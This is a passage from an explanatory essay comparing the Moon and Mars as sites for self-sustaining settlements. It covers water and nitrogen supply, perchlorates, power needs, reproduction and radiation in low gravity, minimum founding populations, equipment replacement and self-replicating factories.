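The astronomer Ian Crawford, quoted in KSL's *Cities won't survive on the moon as there isn't enough water*, thinks that large settlements would need to import water, or at least hydrogen to combine with oxygen from lunar rock. Hydrogen is only a ninth of water's mass, but replacing the water a million people lose each year would still take about 930,000 tonnes of it, or 9,300 cargo flights of 100 tonnes a year. If the hydrogen came from Earth, the city would fail the ships-stop test. McDowell suggests that deliveries might one day come from asteroids or the moons of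 Saturn, though he can't see how to do this with current technology.

The water limit is therefore a much stronger argument against a lunar city of a million than against a lunar refuge. Ten thousand people could live for centuries on the smaller reserve, so water need not stop the Moon from serving as a backup if that few people can run all the industry they depend on.

### Mars and the Moon compared

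| Resource | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Ice in dark polar craters, amount uncertain | Ice at the poles and under the ground across much of the planet |
| Carbon | Scarce | Atmosphere is about 95% carbon dioxide |
| Nitrogen | Scarce, with traces in polar soil | 2.6% of the atmosphere |
| Soil chemistry | Free of perchlorates as far as settlers need worry | 0.4–0.6% perchlorate where the Phoenix lander dug |
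| Sunlight | As strong as at Earth, but nights last 14 days except on some polar ridges | About 40% as strong, with nights of about 12 hours and occasional dust storms |

Water is the clearest difference. Scientists have identified more than five million cubic kilometres of ice on Mars. At the rate of loss in Elvis and McDowell's calculation, a million people would take hundreds of millions of years to use it up. *Autonomous Robot Swarms for Off-World Construction and Resource Mining* (2019) points out that miners on Mars would not have to go to the poles to get it.

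*Mars Seed* (2026) proposes extracting water from buried ice with the kind of well that already supplies the American research station at the South Pole. Operators pump hot water down into the ice, melt a cavity and pump the meltwater up. A well producing 400 litres a day for ten years would leave a cavity of about 1,600 cubic metres, a tenth of the maximum size at the South Pole. It would supply 146 tonnes a year, five times what 1,000 people would lose from their personal water at 98 per cent recovery. Farming could add much larger losses. Turyshev calculates that losing 1 per cent of the water that passes through the settlement's farm would mean replacing 821 tonnes a year, more than five such wells could supply.

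On the Moon, nitrogen could run out sooner than water. It leaks through seals and escapes each time somebody opens an airlock, although breathing doesn't use it up. Crops also need nitrogen in a chemical form they can absorb. Turyshev's settlement holds about 91 tonnes in its living space and loses about 5 tonnes a year. On Mars, a processing plant could replace this loss by drawing in 0.8 cubic metres of outside air per second. That is a modest rate for industrial equipment, but nobody has run such a plant there. The Moon has no air to draw on. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* concludes that settlers must import or recycle every major biological element except hydrogen and oxygen. A lunar village with 50 tonnes of nitrogen to spare would reach its safe minimum after ten years, while the craters still held enough ice for thousands of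 years. Better airlocks would postpone the shortage, since airlocks account for a third of the loss, but would not prevent it.

The main chemical drawback of Mars is its perchlorates, salts that interfere with the thyroid gland and that crops can take up. At the concentration measured by the Phoenix lander, 1,000 tonnes of soil would contain 4 to 6 tonnes of them. In an experiment with artificial Martian soil, heating it to 470 °C removed nearly all the perchlorate, and so did washing it three times with water that the experimenters then distilled. Microbes did less well. They improved over three rounds of selection but almost stopped working in the fourth and fifth, which is a reason not to judge a biological process by its best run. The simplest course is to grow crops in nutrient solution and keep raw soil out of the food supply, as a lunar farm would also have to do.

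### Power

Growing food dominates the demand for power. *Pantheon habitat made from regolith, with a focusing solar reflector* cites experiments in which about 13 square metres of crops under intense light could feed one person, and recommends 50 to allow for crop failures and less productive plants. Turyshev uses the same 50 square metres and lights them electrically for 16 hours a day. Only 1.8 per cent of the electricity ends up as energy in food. For 1,000 residents the loads are:

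| Use | Average power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Crop lighting | 6.7 |
| Removing the moisture that crops give off | 2.1 |
| Processing air and water | 1.5 |
| Food preparation, homes, clinics and computers | 1.0 |
| Moving air and water around | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.8 |

A settlement of 1,000 people would need 11.8 kilowatts per resident, excluding manufacturing, which is about eight times the average electricity use of an American. The figure ranges from 7 to 27 kilowatts depending on the assumed crop area and light. In 2025 NASA set out to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor on the Moon, and the settlement would need about 118 reactors of that size running continuously.

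Elvis and McDowell consider power only a weak constraint on the Moon. Some crater rims near the poles are in almost constant sunlight, and Gough reports that they suggest upright solar arrays up to a kilometre high that turn to follow the Sun around the horizon. Elvis and McDowell find that solar or fission power could support a million people if industry used no more than twice as much power as homes. The solar construction would be vast. At 11.8 kilowatts each, a million people would need about 29 square kilometres of panels that convert 30 per cent of the light, or a row of kilometre-high arrays 29 kilometres long.

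Away from the Moon's polar ridges, night lasts about 14 days, so *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* notes that growers might have to light crops entirely by electricity. Supplying the full load of 1,000 people through one night would take about 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 20,000 tonnes of batteries at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A settlement there would almost certainly use nuclear reactors.

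An article in Quillette (2026) argues that Mars has the advantage because its thin atmosphere blocks solar flares well enough for settlers to grow crops on the surface in thin-walled greenhouses. Sunlight could remove most of the lighting load, which is more than half of the total. But the greenhouses would have to hold air pressure against a near-vacuum and stay warm through nights far colder than any in Antarctica, and their crops would get less than half the light that reaches Earth. Dust would also settle on the glass and any solar panels. Panels that lose a fifth of their output to dust need a quarter more area to compensate, and a planet-wide storm can block most direct sunlight for weeks. Settlers who relied on sunlight would need months of stored food and enough backup power to keep the air breathable until the sky cleared.

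## Whether people could have healthy children off Earth

Even with reliable air, water, food and power, a settlement will last only if children grow up healthy there and go on to have healthy children of their own. If the settlers' daughters reached adulthood with few viable eggs, the population would look sound for two or three decades and then collapse.

No mission has tested whether people can have healthy children off Earth. Only the twelve Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon have lived in partial gravity, at 0.165 of Earth's, and none stayed much longer than three days. Nobody has lived in Mars's gravity, which is 0.38 of Earth's. National Geographic's *Can Humans Get Pregnant in Space?* notes that NASA bars pregnant people from flying, and that several astronauts have had healthy babies after returning. In a review covered by ScienceAlert, the embryologist Giles Palmer and eight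 other scientists write that little is known about human reproduction on long missions despite 65 years of spaceflight. Most of the other evidence comes from mice and rats in low orbit, where Earth's magnetic field deflects much of the radiation that reaches Mars.

### Low gravity

Japan's space agency has a centrifuge on the International Space Station that spins caged mice to produce any gravity up to Earth's (1 *g*). *Development of new experimental platform ‘MARS’* reports its first trial, in which 12 male mice spent 35 days either weightless or at 1 *g*. The weightless mice lost bone density and leg muscle, while those at 1 *g* matched mice on the ground. This suggests that spinning can replace gravity, at least for adult muscle and bone over a month.

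*Lunar gravity prevents skeletal muscle atrophy but not myofiber type shift* (Hayashi, Fujita and colleagues, 2023) reports that mice kept at the Moon's gravity for about a month maintained their muscle mass, but some of their slow, enduring fibres turned into fast ones that tire sooner. According to Turyshev, mice on the same two lunar-gravity flights also had about 30 per cent less spongy bone at the lower end of the thighbone than mice on the ground.

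Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, then tested gravity levels in between. They kept 24 male mice in space for about 27 days at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 *g*. One mouse died and the researchers excluded another, leaving five or six in each group. Forelimb grip strength fell at 0 and 0.33 *g* but did not change significantly at 0.67 or 1 *g*. In a calf muscle that holds the body upright, the shift in fibre type was partial at 0.33 *g* and absent at 0.67 *g*. The lowest tested level that preserved these measures was 0.67 *g*.

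Tsuji and colleagues call 0.67 *g* a critical threshold, but they tested nothing between 0.33 and 0.67 *g*, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that range, and Mars's gravity, 0.38 *g*, is near the bottom of it. The study may also slightly overestimate the harm from low gravity, because the mice at 0.33 *g* spent 29 hours weightless between the end of spinning and landing, three times as long as those at 0.67 *g*. The larger limitation for a settlement is that every animal was an adult male. Settlers could exercise to make up for some lost muscle, but no centrifuge study shows how a fetus or a growing skeleton responds to a lifetime at 0.38 *g*.

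### Conception, pregnancy and grandchildren

The earliest stages of reproduction may be the least sensitive to gravity. *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, a 2025 review, explains that a human embryo floats in fluid until it attaches to the lining of the womb in its second week, when it is still a fraction of a millimetre across. At that scale, the forces between molecules and surfaces are far stronger than the embryo's weight.

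Experiments in orbit partly support this. Researchers on the Space Station thawed two-cell mouse embryos and grew them for four days into blastocysts, the hollow balls of about a hundred cells that implant in the womb, both in weightlessness and at 1 *g*. But in *Development of mouse preimplantation embryos in space*, Lei and colleagues (2020) report that only 34 per cent of the embryos they grew on a satellite became blastocysts, compared with 60 and 57 per cent in two control groups on Earth, one of which grew in the same kind of sealed container. Radiation could be part of the reason, since *A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* notes that the satellite embryos had damaged DNA.

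The same review describes an experiment on Earth that imitated weightlessness by constantly turning mouse embryos. When the researchers transferred the resulting blastocysts to female mice, 16 per cent became live pups, compared with 37 per cent of the controls. *Effects of gravity, microgravity or microgravity simulation on early mouse embryogenesis* attributes the lower birth rate mainly to the turning, which stresses the cells, so the result is poor evidence about space. Newer samples may provide better evidence. Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026) reports that a capsule returned mouse embryos to Earth in May 2026 for detailed comparison with controls. Shi's *Chinese scientists have bad news on having babies in space* (2026) reports the first conversion in orbit of human embryonic stem cells into germ cells, which give rise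 to eggs and sperm.

Sperm seem to survive spaceflight well. *Male mice, caged in the International Space Station for 35 days* (Matsumura, Noda and colleagues, 2019) reports that the males sired healthy young after returning to Earth. A later study of mice that had also spent 35 days in space found chemical changes in their sperm and altered activity in 24 liver genes in their offspring. Its researchers reported no liver problems in the offspring, according to *Human development and reproduction in space* (Jain and colleagues, 2023).

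Pregnancy in orbit has been studied much less, and no mammal has gone from conception to birth in space. In 1979 Soviet scientists put two male and five female rats on a satellite and removed the barrier between them during the flight. *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space* reports that two females later showed signs of early pregnancy but that none gave birth. The control rats on the ground did not become pregnant either, so the failure may have had nothing to do with space. Other teams flew rats that were already pregnant and let them give birth on Earth. *Microgravity impairs endocrine signaling and reproductive health of women* reports that after one flight the fetuses were underweight and more pups than usual died in their first week, but that litters were of normal size after two later two-week flights.

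The most worrying result is that mice born healthy to mothers who had been in space were less fertile as adults. In NASA's Rodent Research 20 mission, summarised in *NASA Spaceline Current Awareness List 1207* (2026), Hong, Christenson and colleagues sent female mice to the Space Station for 42 days and mated them five days after landing. The mothers were almost as fertile as mice that had stayed on Earth, but their daughters had fewer litters and fewer pups over nine months. Blood tests had already pointed to a reduced supply of eggs when the daughters were 21 days old, and the granddaughters had reduced supplies too. Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids* reports that the daughters also differed from other mice in muscle and behaviour.

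If the same thing happened to people, doctors would see normal pregnancies and normal babies for some twenty years before the trouble appeared. But the experiment did not identify the cause. Turyshev lists weightlessness, radiation and the stress of launch and landing as possibilities, and thinks other teams must repeat the work with designs that separate these causes. The daughters developed from eggs that had been in orbit inside their mothers, so the space environment could have damaged the eggs directly. Children on Mars would have some gravity, which might protect them, but they and their mothers would spend their whole lives there instead of 42 days.

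### Radiation and shielding

Scientists measure radiation dose in millisieverts, a unit weighted for how much harm each kind of radiation does to living tissue. People on Earth receive about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. NASA's Curiosity rover measured a rate on Mars equivalent to about 232 a year, nearly a hundred times as much. An instrument on the rover recorded a higher rate during the flight there, and at that rate a 180-day crossing would add about 330. Women are born with all their eggs, so a settler's eggs would receive the dose from the crossing before she reached Mars.

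Most of this radiation consists of galactic cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system. They are hard to stop because they break up atoms in the shield and release more particles. Turyshev gives calculated doses for different amounts of cover on Mars, and the table adds the equivalent depth of loose soil.

| Cover (tonnes per square metre) | Depth of loose soil (metres) | Dose (millisieverts a year) |
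|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 232 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 295 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 81 |
| 5.6 | 3.7 | 15 |
| 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

A thin layer of soil makes the radiation dose higher than no cover at all. Turyshev's reference settlement has a target of 10 millisieverts a year, which takes 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre, or about 4.2 metres of loose soil. Machines moving 100 tonnes a day would need 4.3 years to cover the living and working space of all 1,000 residents. This is slow but ordinary earthmoving, and the soil would protect every later generation.

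Under 5.6 metres of soil, residents could spend only about 272 hours a year outside, or 45 minutes a day, before exceeding the target of 10 millisieverts a year. Sunlit farms would save electricity but would need robots to tend them, because someone who worked 2,000 hours a year in a thin-walled greenhouse would receive about 55 millisieverts. The target is a planning figure, and nobody has established what dose of cosmic rays is safe for a fetus or a child. But settlers could bring doses close to Earth's by using more soil. On the Moon, China's Chang'e 4 lander measured about 1.4 millisieverts a day, or roughly 500 a year, and Turyshev warns that planners can't apply the Martian shielding figures there.

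### Spinning habitats

Settlers can't add gravity in the same way, but they can spin a building. A person standing on the inside wall of a rotating structure feels an acceleration equal to the radius multiplied by the square of the rotation rate. To produce 1 *g*, a habitat that turns twice a minute needs a radius of 224 metres, and one that turns four times a minute needs 56 metres. Faster rotation makes people dizzy when they move their heads. In a 1965 study, four aviators spent 12 days in a room that turned ten times a minute. Turyshev regards two to four turns a minute as a credible range for experiments. Nobody has lived in a rotating habitat for years or grown up in one.

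A rotating habitat could be huge or fairly modest. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) gives a radius of 830 metres for the Stanford torus, a wheel-shaped space city designed in the 1970s for 10,000 people. Turyshev calculates that a steel cylinder 500 metres long with a 224-metre radius would need a shell of about 670,000 tonnes, mainly to hold in the air. But two 100-tonne modules spinning around each other would need less than two tonnes of load-bearing cable to join them, which is light enough for an early experiment.

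Builders of a spinning habitat in space would have to bring its radiation shielding from elsewhere. On Mars they could use the soil, but a centrifuge there would need enormous bearings, airtight seals and banked floors. A centrifuge turning twice a minute would need a radius of about 207 metres and a floor tilted 68 degrees from the horizontal to give 1 *g* in combination with Mars's gravity. If 0.67 *g* were enough, the radius would fall to about 123 metres.

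Perhaps only expectant mothers and children would need to live in the centrifuge. In a stable population of 1,000 spread evenly over ages up to 75, about 270 people would be under 20, so the centrifuge would still have to house several hundred people, including parents and carers. Short visits might not be enough, since half an hour a day in a centrifuge did not fully protect volunteers' fitness in a 60-day bed-rest study.

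### How many founders

Even if its babies are healthy, a population that starts too small can die out through inbreeding or bad luck. The minimum viable population is the smallest founding group expected to avoid this under a given set of assumptions. Published estimates range from about 100 to more than 40,000 people. Most come from studies of starships, whose passengers would be as isolated as a settlement without supply ships.

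Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, estimated that a 6,300-year voyage would need a crew of at least 98. They simulated the voyage 100 times for each crew size, drawing births, deaths, infertility and accidents at random. The ship held up to 500 people, and each year the program allowed more births if there was room. Women could have children only between 32 and 40, and the program rejected couples whose children would be inbred. About half the voyages succeeded with 50 founders, at least 94 per cent with 68 or more, and all of them with 98.

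Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The simulation included a plague that killed 30 per cent of the crew, but it came in the year 2500, long after the ship had filled up, and Marin and Beluffi accept that an earlier one could be fatal. They call 98 a lower limit because the program leaves out mutation, natural selection and the random loss of gene variants. The simulation also can't have prevented all inbreeding. Seven generations back, a person has 128 places in the family tree, and if only 98 founders can fill them, relatives must have had children together.

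*Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith 2014) recommends 40,000 people, from a range of roughly 14,000 to 44,000, for a voyage of only five generations, or about 150 years. About 23,400 of the 40,000 would be of reproductive age. Smith wanted the travellers to arrive in good health, with their genetic diversity largely intact, after at least one severe catastrophe. In *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* he argues for "a good margin for the case of disaster".

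Inbreeding alone does not require anything like 40,000 people. The standard formula for a randomly mating population is

inbreeding after *G* generations = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 2*N*)^*G*

where *N* is the number of people who effectively contribute genes. With Smith's 23,400 breeders, five generations would add about 0.01 per cent. Turyshev calculates that holding the increase to 5 per cent over 40 generations, or about a thousand years, takes around 390 breeders, and holding it to 1 per cent takes nearly 2,000. At Smith's ratio of breeders to residents, these come to about 670 and 3,400 people. For comparison, the children of first cousins have an inbreeding level of 6.25 per cent. Most of the gap between 98 and 40,000 therefore comes from how much diversity and how large a disaster each researcher wanted the population to withstand, and from how strictly each would manage who has children with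 whom.

Marin and Beluffi also showed that birth rates can matter more than the number of founders. When they applied an earlier researcher's fixed rule that women have about two children each, between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage and a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years. Two children per woman is too few to replace a population when some women are infertile and some children die young. In Turyshev's example, a settlement where 95 per cent of girls reach adulthood and 90 per cent of women have children needs 2.34 births per mother, or about 2.1 per woman. Most rich countries are well below this. Turyshev insists that such figures cannot justify compulsory reproduction, so settlers would have to choose to have larger families than most of their relatives on Earth.

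A few hundred settlers could bring frozen sperm and embryos from thousands of donors, which would answer Smith's concern about genetic diversity. Freeze-dried mouse sperm kept on the Space Station for almost six years produced young on Earth. *Germline transmission of cryopreserved mouse spermatogonial stem cells* reports the same result for sperm-producing cells kept there for six months. But a woman would still have to carry each embryo to term in Martian gravity, since no artificial womb can do so. The number of workers that local industry needs sets a separate minimum population, which could well be higher.

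### The wait for a second generation

Robots could build homes before anyone arrives, but they cannot make children grow up faster. A girl conceived on Mars would need about 20 years to grow up and have a child, and doctors would then have to monitor that child's development for several more years. Observing one generation from conception to its own healthy children would therefore take at least 20 years, and more realistically 25.

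Following a convincing sample of children to adulthood would take decades. If doctors saw no case of a particular disorder in 300 births, they could be 95 per cent confident only that it affected fewer than about 1 per cent of babies. A settlement of 1,000 people would have about 13 births a year if its population were stable, or 23 if it grew by 1 per cent a year, so 300 births would take 13 to 23 years. The last of those children would turn 20 between 33 and 43 years after the first was born. Before anyone could responsibly have children there, the settlement would also need shielded homes, a maternity hospital and encouraging results from animals, so the count could not start at the first landing.

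Settlers could build factories during this wait, so it sets a minimum lead time but need not add to the time that building takes. More precisely, it is the minimum time before anyone could know that a settlement is self-sustaining. If human development tolerates 0.38 *g*, a town that lost contact with Earth in its tenth year could raise healthy grandchildren, though nobody could have counted on that beforehand. A bad result would restart the wait. If the first daughters proved infertile at 25 and the settlers moved the next children into a centrifuge, they would need another 25 years to find out whether that had worked.

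Animal experiments can reveal problems sooner. Mice go from conception to parenthood in about three months, and *Mammalian Multi-Generational Studies in Space* (Ronca, Alwood and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper on following them through successive generations. Turyshev sketches a programme with both sexes and six gravity levels, including those of Mars and the Moon. It would need at least 828 animals to show that each group was close enough to normal, and more because littermates resemble one another. Tsuji's experiment used 24 mice. Turyshev thinks experiments of this kind could be done within 10 to 20 years. They could start in Earth orbit long before anyone lives on Mars, so they need not delay a settlement. Health problems in mice at 0.38 *g*, the gravity on Mars, would be a strong reason to change the settlement's design. Healthy mice would be weaker evidence that people could have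 healthy children there, because a mouse pup weighs about a gram at birth after three weeks in the womb, while a human baby weighs over three kilograms and spends some twenty years building its skeleton and brain.

Medicine could help with particular problems. Fertility clinics could screen embryos, and women could bank eggs before leaving Earth and carry them in a heavily shielded box to protect them from radiation on the trip. Each treatment would need testing in low gravity. Turyshev does not count on genetic changes to adapt children to Mars, since nobody has shown that any such change works or is safe.

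Artificial gravity is the best chance of avoiding most of the wait. If children lived at 1 *g* under several metres of soil, conditions would be close enough to Earth's for the long human record of pregnancy and childhood to apply, so doctors would have far less to prove. Settlers could choose this from the beginning, without waiting for the animal results. But they would have to keep a machine more than 400 metres across rotating for as long as people had children there, and make every replacement bearing, seal and motor themselves.

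## The people, skills and machines needed for local industry

To make a replacement bearing, a settlement needs the right steel, a machine to grind it and an instrument to check the result to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The grinding machine has its own bearings, motors and electronics, and making each of those takes further materials, machines and skilled workers. An independent settlement would have to run every such supply chain itself, from raw rock, ice and air to the finished part.

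### The last few per cent of imports

Settlers would probably start by making the heaviest products. Turyshev expects them to begin with soil for radiation cover and roads, and to add water, oxygen, glass and simple metal parts as each process is shown to work. Seals, precision bearings, catalysts, sensors, electronics and medicines would keep coming from Earth for much longer. They weigh little, but each has a long production chain. A settlement could make 99 per cent of its equipment by mass and still fail without the other 1 per cent.

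Economists' input–output tables provide a test of whether an economy can supply itself. For every product,

total output − output used up in making other things ≥ what residents need

where the residents' needs include replacement equipment. If miners wear out ten drill bits to dig the ore for nine, the mine will eventually stop. The condition must hold for each product separately, so a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of catalysts.

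Light items are at least easy to stockpile. Turyshev's 1,000 residents need about 1,810 tonnes of new equipment a year, so the last 1 per cent comes to 18 tonnes, and nine 100-tonne cargo flights could deliver fifty years' supply. A city of a million would need about 9,000 flights to stock up for the same period. Chips can keep for decades in dry storage, but rubber seals harden and most medicines expire within a few years. Planners would also have to guess which parts will fail. If a settlement has 20 copies of a unit that lasts 30 years on average, about three will fail in five years, but Turyshev calculates that settlers need eight spares to be 99 per cent sure of having enough. If they could make or repair a unit in about five weeks, one spare would be enough.

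After a catastrophe on Earth, a stockpile could give settlers decades to learn how to make the parts they had been importing, though it would not make the settlement self-sustaining. They would also have to manage without some imports that take up little or no cargo space, such as software updates, expert advice and the reference standards that keep instruments accurate.

### The equipment equation

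The amount of equipment that a settlement must make depends on wear and growth. For each resident,

output needed per year = (retirement rate + population growth rate) × equipment per resident

Turyshev divides the 30 tonnes of equipment per resident in his reference settlement into six classes. The last column below is the mass divided by the lifetime he assumes.

| Class of equipment | Tonnes per resident | Assumed lifetime (years) | Replacement (tonnes a year) |
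|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Pressurised buildings | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| Power | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Cooling and heating | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Industry, vehicles, tools and measuring instruments | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.51 |

Population growth of 1 per cent a year adds 0.30 tonnes, which brings the total to about 1.8 tonnes per resident per year, roughly the weight of a large car. Half of the replacement goes into industry, vehicles and tools, so the factories use the largest share of what they make.

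The lifetimes are planning assumptions. Turyshev's benchmark for the industrial class is American metalworking machinery, which lasts 12 to 28 years depending on the trade, but nobody has run a factory in Martian dust. The total is 1.2 tonnes with the longest lifetimes he considers and 3.3 tonnes with the shortest. In simulations of Mars One, spare parts came to dominate the cargo, which is a reason to take the upper end seriously.

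Local manufacturing also needs power. Turyshev assumes that making equipment takes 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and that a fifth of the output fails inspection, so each usable kilogram takes 37.5 kilowatt-hours. Smelting aluminium alone takes about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Making all 1,810 tonnes on site would raise the settlement's average demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. If settlers made half and imported the rest, demand would be 15.7 megawatts, and ships would have to land about 20 cargoes of 100 tonnes at every launch opportunity. Varying the assumed equipment lifetimes gives a range of 17 to 26 megawatts for full local manufacture. Varying the energy per kilogram as well widens the range to 13.5 to 59 megawatts.

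Wear also stretches the time that it takes to build the settlement. The stock of equipment changes each year by

output − retirement rate × stock

If nothing wore out, a settlement that started with 3,000 tonnes of working equipment and made 3,000 tonnes a year would take 9 years to reach the 30,000 tonnes that 1,000 people need. With wear it would take about 13 years, because replacements take up a growing share of output, reaching half by the end. A settlement that made only 1,000 tonnes a year would never reach 30,000 tonnes, because its stock would level off at about 19,900 tonnes, where wear equals output. If equipment wore out as fast as Turyshev's shortest lifetimes imply, reaching 30,000 tonnes would take 60 years even at 3,000 tonnes a year.

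The 13 years start only once the first 3,000 tonnes is working, so they exclude design, shipping and installation. The estimate also does not specify who would do the work.

### Population estimates from 22 to a million

Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement differ enormously, largely because they are answers to different questions. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimum of 22 people. Jean-Marc Salotti of the University of Bordeaux calculates 110 in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*. Musk's figure is a million.

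| Estimate | Question | What comes from Earth | Expertise supposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Can a mining crew withstand stress and accidents? | Food, minerals and new people | Management and engineering |
| 110 | Are there enough working hours to survive? | A modest initial stock of tools | Every trade in a few simple industries, with one or two people in each |
| 1,000,000 | Are there enough people for a full range of industries? | Nothing, once complete | A division of labour like that of a modern country |

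Arguello and colleagues built an agent-based model, which simulates each settler separately. Each has one of four personality types and some skill in management and engineering. The colony starts with finished buildings, working food, air and water systems, and a nuclear generator. A ship is due every 78 weeks with enough food to last until the next one, and sometimes with four new people. Accidents and lost shipments happen at random. The figure of 22 therefore applies to crews at a supplied outpost, not to people living without supplies.

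Salotti did ask about survival without help. In his model, settlers survive if

sum over all activities of (*r* ÷ *n*^*a*) < 0.3125 × hours in a year

where *r* is the time that one person living alone would need for an activity each year, *n* is the number of settlers and *a* measures how much sharing helps. If *a* is 0, sharing saves nothing, and if it is 1, one person's work serves everybody. Salotti sorts the activities into five groups: life support and farming, energy, industry, construction, and social life. As the settlement grows, each person's share of the work falls, and at 110 people it drops below the time available.

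Salotti allows a generous amount of time for work, 31.25 per cent of all hours averaged over the whole population, and assumes that a quarter of the settlers are too young or too old to work. The rest would have to work ten hours a day, every day of the year, although this includes cooking, childcare and organised social life. At 110 people, these activities take half of the total, which leaves about 150,000 hours per Earth year, or 75 full-time jobs. The people in these jobs would have to grow the food, run the power plant, mine and refine ores, make chemicals and clothes, and put up buildings. At Turyshev's rate they would also have to make about 200 tonnes of equipment a year.

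The minimum population is also very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for every activity. Then the minimum is 110 if one person alone would need about 10.5 times the hours available. If the workload were twice as large, the minimum would be 440, and if it were three times as large, 990. With the original workload but an *a* of 0.4, it would be about 360. Salotti calls his figure a rough estimate, and a small underestimate of the work needed to make, say, a water pump from Martian ore would raise it considerably.

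The settlement would also have limited expertise. About 82 of the 110 people could work. If each mastered one trade, and two people knew every trade in case one died, the settlement would have 41 trades. The United States government's occupational classification lists 867 occupations. Salotti's settlers would need fewer trades because they would run as few industries as possible, but many would need several professions. They would also have to work quickly, because he expects modern tools from Earth to last only about ten years.

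The case for a million people rests on the breadth of modern industry, though Musk did not derive the number from a list of factories and workers. Casey Handmer, a physicist who has written about industry on Mars, also estimates about a million. Iceland lends this some support, since it has about 400,000 people and a high standard of living, and imports nearly all its vehicles, computers and machine tools. However, it imports them because that is cheaper, and its people might be able to make simpler versions if they had to. On the other hand, a million people may not be enough to make modern goods, since no country makes the most advanced chips without foreign machines. If half of a million residents had jobs, there would be almost 600 workers per occupation on average, which would be plenty for most trades but few for designing a chip factory.

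*Mars Colonization* cites the astronomer Chris Impey for a minimum population of 5,000, in a passage about whether settlers would have enough children. Like the genetic minimums, this figure doesn't establish that so few people could run the necessary industry.

A large population can still depend on Earth. *City NPC* (Donofrio and Kirk, 2021) plans a city of a million people who would make their own steel, glass and concrete, but Earth would supply the first industrial printers and forty nuclear reactors of about 2,500 tonnes each. Each reactor's core would need replacing every seven years. The reactors would provide 5.6 kilowatts per person, less than a third of what Turyshev's residents use with full local manufacturing. The plan also expects immigration to fill the city in 90 years, but its 20 ships carrying 100 people each about every two years would bring only about 90,000 people in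 that time.

### Keeping skills alive

A settlement that starts with all the necessary skills must also teach them to its children. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to argue that small isolated populations find this hard. Rising seas separated the island from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and he thought its people had later lost some of their more complex tools. In his model, learners copy the most skilled person they know, and most of them do slightly worse. In a large population, someone is likely to do better than the teacher by luck or talent, and the next generation copies that person. In a small one, this happens too rarely to make up for the errors. For a population of *N* learners,

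change in average skill per generation = −*α* + *β* × (0.58 + ln *N*)

where *α* measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher and *β* how much learners vary. Skill declines when *N* is below a threshold, and harder skills have higher thresholds. If *α* ÷ *β* is 7, the threshold is about 600 people. If it is 8 the threshold is 1,700, and if it is 9 it is 4,500.

Other researchers have criticized both the model and the example. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's objection that the result depends on two strong assumptions, one about how skill varies among people and one that learners reliably copy the best practitioner. When Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) changed the definition of complexity in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, population size mattered much less. According to *Population thinking and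 natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, critics also point to small populations with very complex technology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that found the Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but still made stone tools, clothes and canoes.

The same article describes an experiment in which successive groups of people made paper planes. The planes improved over the generations when participants could look at one earlier participant's plane, but not when they could look at two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Field evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes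 a survey by Collard and others in which more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population size did.

Henrich's threshold is therefore weak evidence that a settlement needs any particular number of people, and settlers would also have manuals, videos and AI models to learn from. A simpler danger is that if only two people know a trade, one accident can kill both. Records help, but they often leave out what experienced workers know by habit. In the 2000s, American nuclear engineers found that they could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which their predecessors had produced in the 1980s, because few records survived and almost all the experts had left. They had to work out the process again, and they had the US government's resources to do it.

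### Machines that build machines

Robots could do much of the work that a small population cannot, especially if they could build more robots. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to a 1980 NASA summer study, which found that self-reproducing machines were possible in theory. The study sketched a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon, with 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair.

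Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting much smaller. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and contains excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth control. It makes a cruder second generation because it cannot copy itself. This second generation is made of poor alloys and is 2.5 times as heavy for the same job. Each later generation is more capable, and the sixth can make everything it needs. In a spreadsheet model with two-year generations, landing 12 tonnes on the Moon eventually produces 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Landing 41 tonnes allows faster manufacturing and produces up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

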